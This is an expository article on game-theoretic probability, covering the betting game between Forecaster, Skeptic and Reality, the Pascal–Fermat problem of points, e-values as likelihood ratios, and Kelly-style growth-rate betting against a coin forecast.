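# Betting games as a foundation for probability: Forecaster, Skeptic and test martingales

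## The game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

Game-theoretic probability builds the theory of probability on a betting game. One player, Forecaster, sets prices for uncertain payoffs. A 30% chance of rain, for instance, is a price of 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A second player, Skeptic, buys and sells at those prices with a limited sum of money, usually imaginary. A third, Reality, announces what happened. If Skeptic ends up rich, the prices were bad. The standard foundation, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, starts from a set of possible outcomes and a measure, a rule that gives each event a number between 0 and 1, rather than a game. The two approaches agree in simple problems, as they already did in 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide a prize.

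### An unfinished contest

In *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, Frongillo (2025) retells the problem with a best-of-three contest for $100 between two evenly matched players, Alexa and Calen. The contest has to stop after Alexa loses the first match. How much of the $100 should she get?

Fermat's method is to count the four ways the two remaining matches can go: win-win, win-loss, loss-win and loss-loss. Alexa takes the prize in only one of them, so she should get a quarter of it, $25.

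Pascal works backwards. If Alexa won the next match, the players would be level and her share would be $50. If she lost, her share would be nothing. Her present share is halfway between these amounts, or $25. A bystander with $25 can also reproduce her prospects by making even bets on single matches. The bystander stakes the $25 on Alexa in the next match and, if she wins, stakes the resulting $50 on her in the last one. This leaves the bystander with $100 if Alexa wins the prize and nothing otherwise.

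In the original letters between Fermat and Pascal, in *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, each player has put in 32 pistoles and the first to three points takes all 64. If one player leads by two points to one, Pascal reasons that he is sure of 32 even if he loses the next throw and has an even chance of winning the other 32. He should therefore take 48 and leave 16, again a quarter of the pot, for the player behind. Working backward, Pascal values a lead of two to nothing at 56 and a lead of one to nothing at 44.

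Counting includes matches nobody would play. If Alexa loses the next match, the contest is over, so "loss-win" never occurs. *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) attributes this objection to Pascal. In the letters it comes from the mathematician Roberval, and Pascal defends Fermat against it. He argues that with two players, playing on after the result is settled cannot change the winner, so stopping and playing on are worth the same. Pascal's own doubt concerned three players. When one needs one point and the others need two each, he thought counting would divide 27 pistoles as 16, 5½ and 5½, while his own method gave 17, 5 and 5. Fermat replied that each sequence of outcomes counts as a win for whoever reaches his target first, and that a correct count also gives 17, 5 and 5.

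Fermat needs the complete list of outcomes and their weights before he can begin, while Pascal's bystander needs only the odds on each match as it comes up. The modern game starts from this weaker requirement.

### The binary game

Take a question that has a yes-or-no answer every day, such as whether it rains, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Skeptic starts with wealth K₀ = 1. In round n:

1. Forecaster announces a probability pₙ between 0 and 1.
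2. Skeptic announces a stake sₙ, which can be any real number, positive or negative.
3. Reality announces yₙ, either 0 or 1.
4. Skeptic's wealth becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

The last line is the capital equation. The stake is a number of tickets, each of which costs pₙ and pays yₙ. A positive stake is a bet on rain, while a negative stake means that Skeptic sells tickets and so bets against rain. Here are three rounds.

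| Round | Forecast p | Stake s | Outcome y | Gain s(y − p) | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −5 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

In the second round, Skeptic thinks 0.2 is far too low and pays 0.5 for two and a half tickets. It rains, the tickets pay 2.5, and he gains 2. In the third round, he thinks 0.7 is too high and sells five tickets for 3.5. It rains again, so he pays out 5 and is left with 2. If the day had been dry, he would have had 7.

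The no-bankruptcy rule, which *Defensive forecasting* writes into the protocol as a restriction on Skeptic, requires him to choose stakes that can never take his wealth below zero, however the other players move. In the binary game, his wealth after either outcome, Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(1 − pₙ) or Kₙ₋₁ − sₙpₙ, must be at least zero, so his stake must lie between −Kₙ₋₁/(1 − pₙ) and Kₙ₋₁/pₙ. In the third round above, with wealth 3.5 and a forecast of 0.7, Skeptic could have bought up to 5 tickets or sold up to about 11.7. If Forecaster announces exactly 0, tickets are free and the stake has no upper limit, so Forecaster has good reason to announce 0 only when he is certain the outcome will be 0.

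Without the rule, a win would not be evidence of anything. Suppose a gambler bets on heads at even odds, first 1, then 2, then 4, doubling after every loss. The first head leaves him 1 ahead. He is nearly certain to get there eventually even with a fair coin, but ten tails in a row would first put him 1,023 in debt. His success is not evidence about the coin, because he risked large losses that the result does not show. Casino gamblers called such systems martingales, and mathematicians adopted the word for wealth processes in general. Shafer (2025), in *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?*, remarks that people ruin themselves by playing martingales that can go deeply negative, and that nobody has ever bankrupted a family by trying to multiply a single euro without risking more.

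Skeptic bets after seeing the forecast but before seeing the outcome. Each player hears every announcement as it is made, which game theorists call perfect information. The protocol doesn't otherwise limit what the players know. Forecaster may have extra information, such as satellite pictures, and Skeptic may have better information still. Forecaster and Reality may even be the same person, trying to make Skeptic lose money.

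This looseness matters less than one would expect, because the theorems concern what Skeptic can guarantee against any opponents. Shafer gives an example with 1,000 forecasts of heads or tails. Starting with capital of 1 and never risking bankruptcy, Skeptic can ensure that either the frequency of heads ends up within 0.1 of the average forecast or he finishes with at least 10. His strategy works whatever the other players do, whether Reality tosses a coin or is malicious, so giving them extra information cannot undermine it.

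### Other prices, and who sets them

A probability for a single event is the simplest thing Forecaster can offer. In the general protocol, as Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, sets it out, Forecaster announces prices for various payoffs, Skeptic decides which to buy, Reality determines what they pay, and Kₙ equals Kₙ₋₁ plus Skeptic's net gain. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, lists the main forms that the offer can take:

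- a probability for an event, with Skeptic free to take either side at the corresponding odds;
- a whole probability distribution for an outcome X, with Skeptic free to buy or sell any payoff that depends on X at its expected value;
- only an estimate of X, at which Skeptic can buy or sell X itself and nothing else;
- an estimate that Forecaster revises daily, so that Skeptic can trade tomorrow's figure at today's;
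- a pair of prices, a higher one at which Skeptic can buy and a lower one at which he can sell.

For consistency, Shafer and colleagues require that Skeptic be able to scale up and combine the gambles on offer, and that no gamble guarantee a profit. A forecaster who sells a rain ticket for 0.3 and a no-rain ticket for 0.6 breaks the last condition, because anyone can buy both for 0.9 and collect 1 whether or not it rains.

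"Expected value" in the second item has its textbook meaning, the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. In the game, this number is a price. If a coin lands heads with probability 1/3, a contract that pays u on heads and v on tails costs u/3 + 2v/3. Working backward, as Pascal did, gives prices for longer stretches of play from the prices for single tosses. Shafer and colleagues use this method to find the probability that two heads in a row come up before two tails in a row. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if this happens, and let a be its value just after a head and b its value just after a tail. After a head, another head pays 1 and a tail leaves a ticket worth b, so a = 1/3 + 2b/3. After a tail, a head leaves a ticket worth a and another tail pays nothing, so b = a/3. The solution is a = 3/7 and b = 1/7, so before the first toss the ticket is worth (1/3)(3/7) + (2/3)(1/7)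 = 5/21. Fermat's method gives the same answer but requires summing an infinite series over HH, THH, HTHH and so on.

In *Probability and Finance as a Game* (Shafer and Vovk, 2001), the main example of Forecaster is a scientific theory, and Skeptic is an imaginary scientist who bets imaginary money at the prices the theory implies. Quantum mechanics needs a fourth player, Experimenter, who decides what to measure before the theory gives probabilities for the result. Forecaster can also be a neural network or a weather service that publishes a chance of rain every evening, with no extra player needed. A stock market can play Forecaster too, with the opening price as the forecast, the closing price as the outcome, and a day trader as Skeptic.

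In statistics, the important case is a hypothesis that specifies a probability distribution for a whole sequence of observations. Such a distribution gives Forecaster a complete strategy, in which he announces in each round the conditional probability of the next observation given those so far. The statistician plays Skeptic. A weather service has no such distribution. Its staff keep rewriting their program, so nobody can say today what it would forecast next month under every possible course of the weather until then. Skeptic can still bet against the service, because the game requires only the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed.

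### From winning bets to bad forecasts

Treating a large Kₙ as evidence of a bad forecaster requires a principle from outside the mathematics, because neither the capital equation nor any theorem can connect the two. In Shafer's 2023 statement of this principle, Skeptic starts with one unit of money and bets round after round without risking more than that unit. The more money he has at the end, the more his success discredits the forecaster. Shafer and Vovk had earlier called much the same idea the fundamental interpretative hypothesis of probability.

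Each part of the principle rules out a way of cheating. Skeptic's result is his final money divided by his initial money, so starting with 1 is only a convenience. He may not add money partway through. He must report the money he holds when he stops, not the most he held, so the Skeptic in the table above can claim to have doubled his money but cannot claim the 3.5 he had after two rounds. Someone who makes several separate attempts against one forecaster must pool them. Five attempts that start with 1 each and end with 12, 0, 0, 0 and 0 turn 5 into 12, which multiplies the money by 2.4.

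Shafer supports the principle by appealing to the common view that someone who keeps losing money on a subject does not know much about it, and he offers no deeper theory. The principle tests forecasts relative to the knowledge and skill of whoever is betting, and leaves open whether the forecasts describe a physical fact or a state of mind. One can also play the game without the principle. Shafer and Vovk point out that followers of Bruno de Finetti, for whom a probability is a price at which a particular person would trade, have no need to claim that the price will withstand a clever opponent.

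A lucky Skeptic can discredit a good forecaster. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (Shafer, 2026) argues that betting language is attractive partly because everyone knows that a gambler's success may be luck. That seems a little hopeful, given how often people mistake lucky investors for wise ones. Shafer's stronger argument is that betting language makes it easier to see that a test is worthless if the tester picks it after seeing the data. This is easy to forget when the result is a probability calculation, but nobody is impressed by a bet that someone would have won but never placed.

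The older way to connect probability to the world is Cournot's principle, that an event of small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. The French scholar Antoine Augustin Cournot wrote in 1843 that a physically impossible event "is one whose probability is infinitely small", and that this remark alone gives the mathematical theory its substance. The mathematician Émile Borel counted a probability below 10⁻⁶ as impossible on the human scale, below 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and below 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* distinguishes this strong form of the principle, which concerns a single trial, from a weak form, in which improbable events merely happen rarely over many trials. It counts Borel, Paul Lévy and Kolmogorov among those who held the strong form. None of the three used the name "Cournot's principle", according to *The origins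 and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018). Shafer (2008), in *What is risk?*, credits the name to Maurice Fréchet.

Philosophers have sometimes ridiculed the principle, and the obvious complaint is that improbable things happen all the time. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, yet one such sequence always turns up. The complaint fails because the principle applies only to events specified in advance. A teacher has to keep stressing this condition, but a bet meets it automatically because it must be placed before the outcome is known.

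Cournot's principle is the all-or-nothing case of the betting principle. Suppose Skeptic picks an event with probability 0.01 and spends his whole unit on it. He gets 100 tickets, so he finishes with 100 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The betting principle also follows from Cournot's principle when Forecaster offers a full distribution. Skeptic's final wealth is then nonnegative and has expected value 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε, which makes becoming rich an event of small probability. Ville's inequality extends this bound to the whole course of play.

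The two principles are close, but betting gives a graded result, since Skeptic can finish with a capital of 7 or 30 and is not limited to a jackpot or nothing. Betting also works when Forecaster offers only an estimate or a pair of prices, even though many events then have no definite probability to call small.

### A short history

Christiaan Huygens explained Pascal's idea clearly in 1657, but Fermat's counting became the usual starting point and grew into measure theory in the twentieth century. The French mathematician Jean Ville brought betting back as a foundation in a 1939 book. He used betting strategies to improve on Richard von Mises's definition of probability as a limiting frequency, and he showed that the laws of probability follow from assuming that a gambler will not multiply the money he risks by a large factor. Ville's forecasts still came from a single probability distribution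 known at the start.

Herbert Robbins and his collaborators brought nonnegative wealth processes into statistics from the 1960s. In the 1980s, A. Philip Dawid argued that one should judge a forecaster only by his forecasts and the outcomes that followed. In the early 1990s, Vladimir Vovk proposed interpreting a high value of Skeptic's wealth directly as evidence. He also replaced Ville's fixed distribution with a free player and allowed that player to offer less than a full distribution. Vovk and Glenn Shafer worked out the framework in *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* (2001). The Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project grew out of that book and has since posted more than 50 working papers. Shafer and Vovk's second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*, appeared in May 2019.

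Most statisticians took little notice of betting games until the arrival of the e-value. An e-value is the payoff of a single bet, which is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, date the study of e-values in their own right to roughly 2020, although the mathematics had long been present in work on wealth processes. In their version of the game, the statistician designs a payoff, buys it for a dollar, and spends whatever it returns on the next one.

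## Why a single bet against a full probability forecast is a likelihood ratio

Suppose the game lasts one round and Forecaster announces a probability distribution P for the outcome y. Skeptic can then buy any payoff that depends on y at its expected value under P. He has one unit of money to spend, and the no-bankruptcy rule requires that his payoff, E(y), never be negative. If he spends the full unit, so that E(y) has expected value 1 under P, then E(y) is the likelihood ratio of some distribution Q to P, even if he didn't have Q in mind.

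### What Skeptic can buy

Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe the purchase as a contract. Skeptic hands over a dollar and specifies how much he gets back for each possible outcome. Forecaster believes P and cares only about his expected profit, so he accepts if the expected payout is at most a dollar. A payoff that he would accept is an e-variable for P. If p(y) is the probability of y under P, the conditions are

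E(y) ≥ 0 for every y, and Σ E(y)p(y) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. For a continuous outcome, p is a density and an integral replaces the sum. An e-variable is exact if its expected value equals 1. The e-value is the amount Skeptic collects once Reality has announced y. If the null hypothesis contains several distributions, the second condition has to hold under each of them.

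The words "at most" allow Skeptic to overpay, for example by spending his dollar on a payoff worth 90 cents. This would be foolish but not unfair to Forecaster. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) rules out overpaying by dividing the payoff by its price, and calls the result the betting score.

The outcome y of a single round may be one coin toss or the complete records of a clinical trial.

### From bet to likelihood ratio and back

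A likelihood ratio compares how probable two distributions make the same data. Take any distribution Q, with probabilities q(y), and consider the payoff q(y)/p(y). Assume for now that p(y) is never zero. The payoff is nonnegative, and its price is

Σ [q(y)/p(y)] p(y) = Σ q(y) = 1.

So every likelihood ratio with P in the denominator is a bet that costs exactly 1.

Conversely, let E be any exact e-variable and define q(y) = E(y)p(y). The values q(y) are nonnegative and add up to the price of E, which is 1, so they are the probabilities of a distribution Q. Dividing by p(y) gives E(y) = q(y)/p(y). Shafer calls Q the alternative implied by the bet.

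The argument has a simple meaning in terms of money. A ticket that pays 1 if y happens costs p(y). To receive E(y) if y happens, Skeptic buys E(y) of these tickets, which cost E(y)p(y) = q(y) in total. So q(y) is the amount of money that Skeptic puts on y, and a probability distribution is a way of dividing one unit of money among the outcomes.

Suppose Forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5, and Skeptic buys a payoff of 1.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails. The price is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Skeptic has put 70 cents on heads and 30 on tails, so his implied alternative, Q, is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If heads comes up, he gets 1.4 because heads is 1.4 times as likely under Q as under Forecaster's P. If y is instead a sequence of eight independent tosses and Skeptic bets on the 70% coin, his payoff is the product of 1.4 for each head and 0.6 for each tail. Seven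 heads and a tail would pay 1.4⁷ × 0.6, or about 6.3.

The stakes of the binary game fit the same pattern. With wealth 1 and a forecast of p, a stake of s tickets implies the alternative probability

q = p + s·p(1 − p).

The smallest stake that the no-bankruptcy rule allows, −1/(1 − p), gives q = 0, and the largest, 1/p, gives q = 1, so in this game the rule is equivalent to requiring that q be a probability. When wealth is not 1, s is the stake divided by wealth. In the earlier three-round table, the Skeptic faced rain forecasts of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 and bet as though the chances were 0.75, 0.47 and 0.40.

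If Q were true, Skeptic would expect to profit. The coin bet's expected payoff under its implied alternative is 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.16, a profit of 0.16. Shafer, who credits a referee with the observation, shows that the expected profit under Q always equals the variance of the payoff under P, because the expected value of E under Q is Σ E(y)q(y) = Σ E(y)²p(y). In the coin bet, each payoff is 0.4 away from its average of 1, so the variance is 0.16. An exact bet with no expected profit under its own alternative must therefore pay 1 on every outcome to which P gives positive probability.

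When p(y) = 0, the ratio q(y)/p(y) requires division by zero, and a ticket on y is free. If Q puts 10% of its probability on such outcomes, the likelihood ratio on the remaining outcomes costs only 0.9, so the equivalence holds only if Q gives probability zero to every outcome that P does. Ramdas and Wang let an e-variable pay an infinite amount on outcomes that are impossible under P. This adds nothing to the price, and if Skeptic collects, he is entitled to reject P outright.

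### Why exact bets waste nothing

An e-variable is admissible if no other e-variable pays at least as much on every outcome and pays more with positive probability under P. Ramdas and Wang prove that, for a single distribution P, the admissible e-variables are precisely the exact ones, and therefore the likelihood ratios.

Suppose first that E has an expected value c below 1. Skeptic can add the shortfall, 1 − c, to the payoff on every outcome. The new payoff has expected value 1, so Forecaster will still sell it for a dollar. It pays more than E on every outcome, so E is not admissible.

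Now suppose that E is exact and that some other payoff is never smaller than E and is larger with positive probability. Its expected value must exceed 1, so Forecaster won't sell it for a dollar and it is not an e-variable. Therefore no e-variable dominates E.

A payoff of 1.3 on heads and 0.5 on tails, for example, is worth only 0.9 if the coin is fair. Skeptic could add the missing 0.1 to both payoffs, which gives the earlier bet of 1.4 and 0.6, or spend it on more of the same payoff, which gives about 1.44 and 0.56. Both bets pay more than the original on heads and on tails, but the first implies a 70% chance of heads and the second about 72%. A wasteful bet therefore has no definite alternative until Skeptic decides how to use the leftover money.

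Over many rounds the corresponding theorem has test martingales in place of likelihood ratios.

### A significance test as an all-or-nothing bet

In a classical test at the 5% level, a statistician picks a set A of outcomes that has probability 0.05 under P, and rejects P if y falls in A. Shafer notes that people often think of such a test as a bet, although textbooks seldom say so. Skeptic spends everything on A, as in the earlier bet on an event of probability 0.01, and gets 20 if y falls in A and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the bet is exact and admissible.

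Its implied alternative is p multiplied by the payoff, which makes every outcome in A 20 times as probable as before and gives every other outcome probability zero. This is P conditional on A. Shafer calls it "usually an unreasonable choice", because it makes rejection certain.

The implied alternative can be a strange distribution, even for coin tossing. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least 59 heads is about 0.044 and the chance of at least 58 is about 0.067, so a one-sided 5% test rejects at 59 heads or more. A bet that pays 20 for a stake of 1 when the test rejects is wasteful, because its expected payoff under a fair coin is only about 0.89. An exact bet on the same event pays about 22.6. Its implied alternative produces about 61 heads on average, as an ordinary biased coin might. But under this alternative, if 58 of the first 99 tosses are heads, the last toss is certain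 to be heads, which no one who suspects a coin of bias would expect.

Statisticians usually choose A with an alternative in mind. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed in 1928 that the tester name an alternative and put into A the outcomes for which the likelihood ratio is largest. Even then, the bet implies a different alternative from the one used to choose A. In one of Shafer's examples, y is normal with standard deviation 10, and its mean is 0 under P and 37 under the tester's alternative. The 5% test rejects when y exceeds 16.445. If y is 16.5, the likelihood ratio of the tester's alternative to P is only 0.48, because 16.5 is more than two standard deviations from 37 but only 1.65 from 0. The all-or-nothing bet still pays 20, which is the likelihood ratio for its own implied alternative, P conditioned on y exceeding 16.445, whose mean is about 20.6. The bet would be the same if the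 tester had suspected a mean of 10 or 60, since every positive mean leads to the same set A.

Payoffs that grow gradually with the data have implied alternatives too, and these can also be surprising. Shafer takes a set of dice throws that the statistician Ronald Fisher analysed in his 1925 textbook. Of 315,672 dice, 106,602 showed a five or a six, when fair dice would have given about 105,224. The excess is 5.2 standard errors, and the p-value, the probability under P of a deviation at least this large, is about 1 in 5 million. Shafer turns the p-value into a bet with the payoff

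1/√(p-value) − 1.

In the normal approximation that Fisher used, the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P, so the expected payoff is the integral of 1/√u − 1 from 0 to 1, which is 2 − 1 = 1. On Fisher's data the bet pays roughly 2,000.

The bet implies an alternative, though nobody started from one. Under this alternative, a deviation as large as Fisher's has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Deviations of more than about 1.15 standard errors are more probable than under P, and smaller ones are less probable. Shafer writes that the two densities agree at a frequency of exactly one third. That can't be right, because the p-value there is 1 and the payoff is 0, so the implied density is 0. The alternative is a peculiar thing to believe about dice, since it makes results very close to fair almost impossible, but the bet is still valid.

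### Betting with a compression program

A file of independent fair coin flips is very hard to compress, so if a program shrinks a file, we have some reason to doubt that the file's bits are random. Chugg and colleagues use this example to show how far an implied alternative can be from anything a person would believe.

Let P be the distribution of n fair coin flips, under which every file of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Let L(y) be the length in bits of the compressed version of file y. For any code whose output remains decodable when several codewords are strung together, Kraft's inequality from information theory gives

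Σ 2^(−L(y)) ≤ 1.

A code can assign short codewords to only a few files. If q(y) = 2^(−L(y)), the bet q(y)/p(y) pays 2^(n − L(y)), and by Kraft's inequality its expected value under P is at most 1. The base-2 logarithm of the payoff is the number of bits saved, so saving one byte multiplies Skeptic's money by 256, and saving 30 bits multiplies it by about a billion.

Ryabko and Monarev, in *Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing*, tried compression as a significance test. They ran the archiving programs RAR and ARJ on the output of RANDU, a random number generator with known defects, and rejected randomness whenever a file became at least one byte shorter. Neither program compressed any of 100 files of 100,000 bits each. At 500,000 bits, RAR compressed all 100 and ARJ compressed 99, and at a million bits both compressed every file. Most of the standard randomness tests they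 ran for comparison did far worse, and at a million bits no test from the established suite rejected more than 7 of the 100 files. Neither archiver compressed any of 100 files of 5 million bits from a source of good random numbers, so the compression test does not simply reject every file.

Ryabko and Monarev's one-byte threshold also applies to codes that guarantee only that different files get different codewords. Such codes can violate Kraft's inequality, in which case 2^(n − L(y)) may not be a valid bet. The significance test is still valid if the tester requires one extra bit of saving.

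The implied alternative Q in the compression bet gives each file y probability 2^(−L(y)). It depends on every design decision in the archiver and has no plausible connection with how RANDU produces its numbers. Chugg and colleagues conclude that a large payoff is strong evidence against fair coin flips but should not count as evidence for Q. This seems right, because Skeptic only needs Q to assign more probability than P does to the kinds of files that turn up, and almost any sensible compression scheme does this for repetitive files.

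The bet is also usually wasteful, because the sum in Kraft's inequality can be less than 1. If every archive begins with the same 10-byte header, Skeptic loses a factor of 2⁸⁰ on every file. He can remove that loss by ignoring the header, but finding the whole shortfall would require summing 2^(−L(y)) over every possible file, which is infeasible for files of a million bits. In practice, Skeptic will sometimes have to settle for a bet he knows is inadmissible.

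### How little admissibility settles

The simplest admissible bet pays 1 whatever happens. It is exact, its implied alternative is P itself, and Skeptic learns nothing from it. A bet on an absurd alternative is also admissible. Against a fair-coin forecast, Skeptic can bet on the alternative that tails has probability 99%, which pays 0.02 on heads and 1.98 on tails. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, his expected payoff is about 0.61, so he should expect to lose money even though the forecast is wrong. A bet on the alternative that heads has probability 70% would have an expected payoff of 1.16, but it doesn't dominate the absurd bet, because it pays less on tails.

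Consider a bet on a single toss that pays a on heads and b on tails. Against a fair-coin forecast, the e-variables are the points (a, b) with a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 2, which form a triangle. The admissible ones lie on its sloping edge, where a + b = 2, and each point on the edge is the bet on a different probability of heads, q = a/2. Admissibility restricts Skeptic to the edge but doesn't determine which point on it he should choose. The same is true for any number of outcomes. Two exact bets have the same average payoff under P, so if they differ on any outcome with positive probability, each must pay more than the other on some outcome.

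To choose a bet, Skeptic needs an opinion about how P might be wrong and a standard for comparing bets, most commonly the expected logarithm of the payoff. The equivalence turns a vague question about payoffs into a clearer one about distributions. It also helps us check other people's bets. Even if a scientist chooses a payoff on a whim and refuses to name an alternative, anyone who knows P and the payoff can multiply them to find the distribution the scientist was in effect betting on.

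This argument depends on the null being a single distribution. Suppose Forecaster claims only that the probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.4. The bet that pays 1.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails has expected value 1 under the first distribution and 0.92 under the second. Multiplying the payoffs by the second distribution's probabilities gives 0.56 and 0.36, which don't add up to 1 and so don't form an implied alternative. Skeptic can't add the missing 0.08 to the payoffs, because that would raise the expected value under the first distribution to 1.08. The bet is therefore admissible without being exact. Ramdas and Wang give a more useful example, where the null contains every distribution of a nonnegative quantity Z whose mean is at most μ. The payoff Z/μ is then an admissible e-variable, but its expected value is less than 1 under every distribution whose mean is below μ.

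## Choosing the bet: growth of wealth and its rivals

Against a fair-coin forecast, Skeptic can bet on any probability q of heads by buying a payoff of 2q on heads and 2(1 − q) on tails. Admissibility doesn't tell him which q to choose. Suppose he believes that heads has probability 0.7. Because he can reinvest what he wins, the expected logarithm of the payoff is a better standard for choosing q than the expected payoff. Maximizing the expected payoff in each round would ruin him over many rounds.

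### Reinvestment and the logarithm

If heads has probability 0.7, the expected payoff of a bet on q is 0.7 × 2q + 0.3 × 2(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.8q. This is largest at q = 1, where Skeptic stakes everything on heads and expects to get back 1.4. If he reinvests everything this way for 100 tosses, his expected wealth is 1.4¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. But he ends with nothing unless all 100 tosses land heads, which has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁶.

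Now let Skeptic make the same bet E in every round, with all his money. His wealth after n rounds is a product,

Kₙ = E(y₁) × E(y₂) × … × E(yₙ),

so its logarithm is a sum. (All logarithms here are natural.) If the outcomes are independent draws from Q, the law of large numbers makes the average of the terms log E(yᵢ) settle down to their expected value,

g = Σ q(y) log E(y).

Skeptic's wealth therefore grows roughly like exp(ng). If two bets have different values of g, the bet with the larger g almost surely eventually stays ahead, and its lead grows exponentially.

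John L. Kelly Jr. made this argument in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1956, and gamblers and investors call the rule of maximising g the Kelly criterion. In a passage that Shafer quotes, Kelly also describes a gambler who may bet one new dollar each week but may not reinvest his winnings. Because that gambler's gains add up instead of multiplying, Kelly advises him to maximise the expected payoff instead of g. So the logarithm comes from the way the bets combine, not from how the gambler values money.

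*Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) calls g the e-power of the bet, by analogy with the power of a test, which is the probability that the test rejects when the alternative is true.

### The best bet when Q is true

The bet that maximises g is the likelihood ratio q/p. For the coin, the growth rate is 0.7 log 2q + 0.3 log 2(1 − q), and its derivative, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7.

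The general proof uses Gibbs's inequality. Skeptic can ignore wasteful bets, since he could scale any of them up and grow faster. Every remaining bet has the form r/p for some distribution R, and the amount by which q/p beats it is

Σ q log(q/p) − Σ q log(r/p) = Σ q log(q/r).

Gibbs's inequality says that the right-hand side is never negative. To see why, note that log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Hence

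Σ q log(r/q) ≤ Σ q(r/q − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

and changing the sign gives the result. Equality requires r = q everywhere, so the best bet is unique.

The quantity Σ q log(q/r) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from R, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Write it as D(Q, R). The best possible growth rate is then D(Q, P), and a Skeptic who bets on the wrong alternative R grows at the rate

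D(Q, P) − D(Q, R).

Skeptic makes money in the long run exactly when his alternative, even if wrong, is closer in this sense to the truth than Forecaster's distribution is.

For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, D(Q, P) is about 0.082, so the best bet multiplies Skeptic's money by about 1.086 per toss. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that, under regularity conditions, the expected number of rounds before the likelihood ratio reaches b is log b divided by the growth rate D(Q, P), with an error of order √(log b). To reach a ratio of 20, Skeptic needs about 36 tosses on average if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and about 149 if it does so 60% of the time.

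### A hundred tosses

Suppose Skeptic bets on 0.7 for 100 tosses and 70 come up heads. He finishes with 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰, or about 3,745. If only 60 come up heads, he loses money, finishing with 0.78, even though 60 heads is fairly good evidence against a fair coin. A bet on 0.6 would have given him 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5.

The formula for the wrong alternative explains the loss. When the true frequency of heads is 60%, the distribution with 70% heads is slightly further from the truth than the fair coin is. A bet on 70% breaks even at a frequency of about 60.3%.

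Skeptic loses more growth by overestimating a bias than by underestimating it by the same factor. If the truth is 0.7 and he bets on 0.6, he still gets about three quarters of the best growth rate. Ramdas and Wang work out the rates for normal data with standard deviation 1 and a forecast mean of 0. When the true mean is μ and Skeptic bets on θ, his growth rate is θμ − θ²/2 per observation. Betting on half the true mean gives him three quarters of the best rate, betting on twice the true mean gives him no growth, and betting on more than that loses money.

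### When the alternative is unknown

Skeptic rarely knows Q. If he can't decide between 0.6 and 0.7, he can split his money equally between two accounts and bet on one alternative with each. His wealth is then the average of what he would have had by betting everything on one alternative or the other, about 4.1 after 60 heads and 2,090 after 70. It is always at least half of what the better alternative alone would have given him.

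With more accounts, he can cover more alternatives. In the limit he spreads his money evenly over every probability θ between 0 and 1. After n tosses with h heads, this uniform mixture is worth

2ⁿ ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, h)],

where C(n, h) is the number of sequences of n tosses with h heads.

| Strategy over 100 tosses | 50 heads | 60 heads | 70 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0.6 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 432 |
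| Bet on 0.7 | 0.00016 | 0.78 | 3,745 |
| Half on each | 0.065 | 4.1 | 2,090 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.12 | 0.91 | 427 |

The mixture also pays 427 after 30 heads, when both of the simple bets would be practically worthless. This protection reduces Skeptic's payoff when the bias is towards heads. If he is sure that any bias is in that direction, he can spread his money only over probabilities above a half, which gives him about 1.8 after 60 heads and 855 after 70.

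Skeptic can also estimate the alternative as the game goes on, using the earlier tosses to compute a new estimate before each bet. In the published discussion of Shafer's paper, Aaditya Ramdas points out that Abraham Wald had already described such plug-in bets in a textbook of the 1940s. If the first toss is a head, the observed frequency of heads is 1, and a Skeptic who bets on that figure stakes everything on a second head. Laplace's rule avoids this by estimating the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Skeptic then makes no bet on the first toss, bets on 2/3 after one head, and bets on 3/4 after two. His wealth always equals that of the uniform mixture, because Laplace's rule gives the mixture's probability for the next toss.

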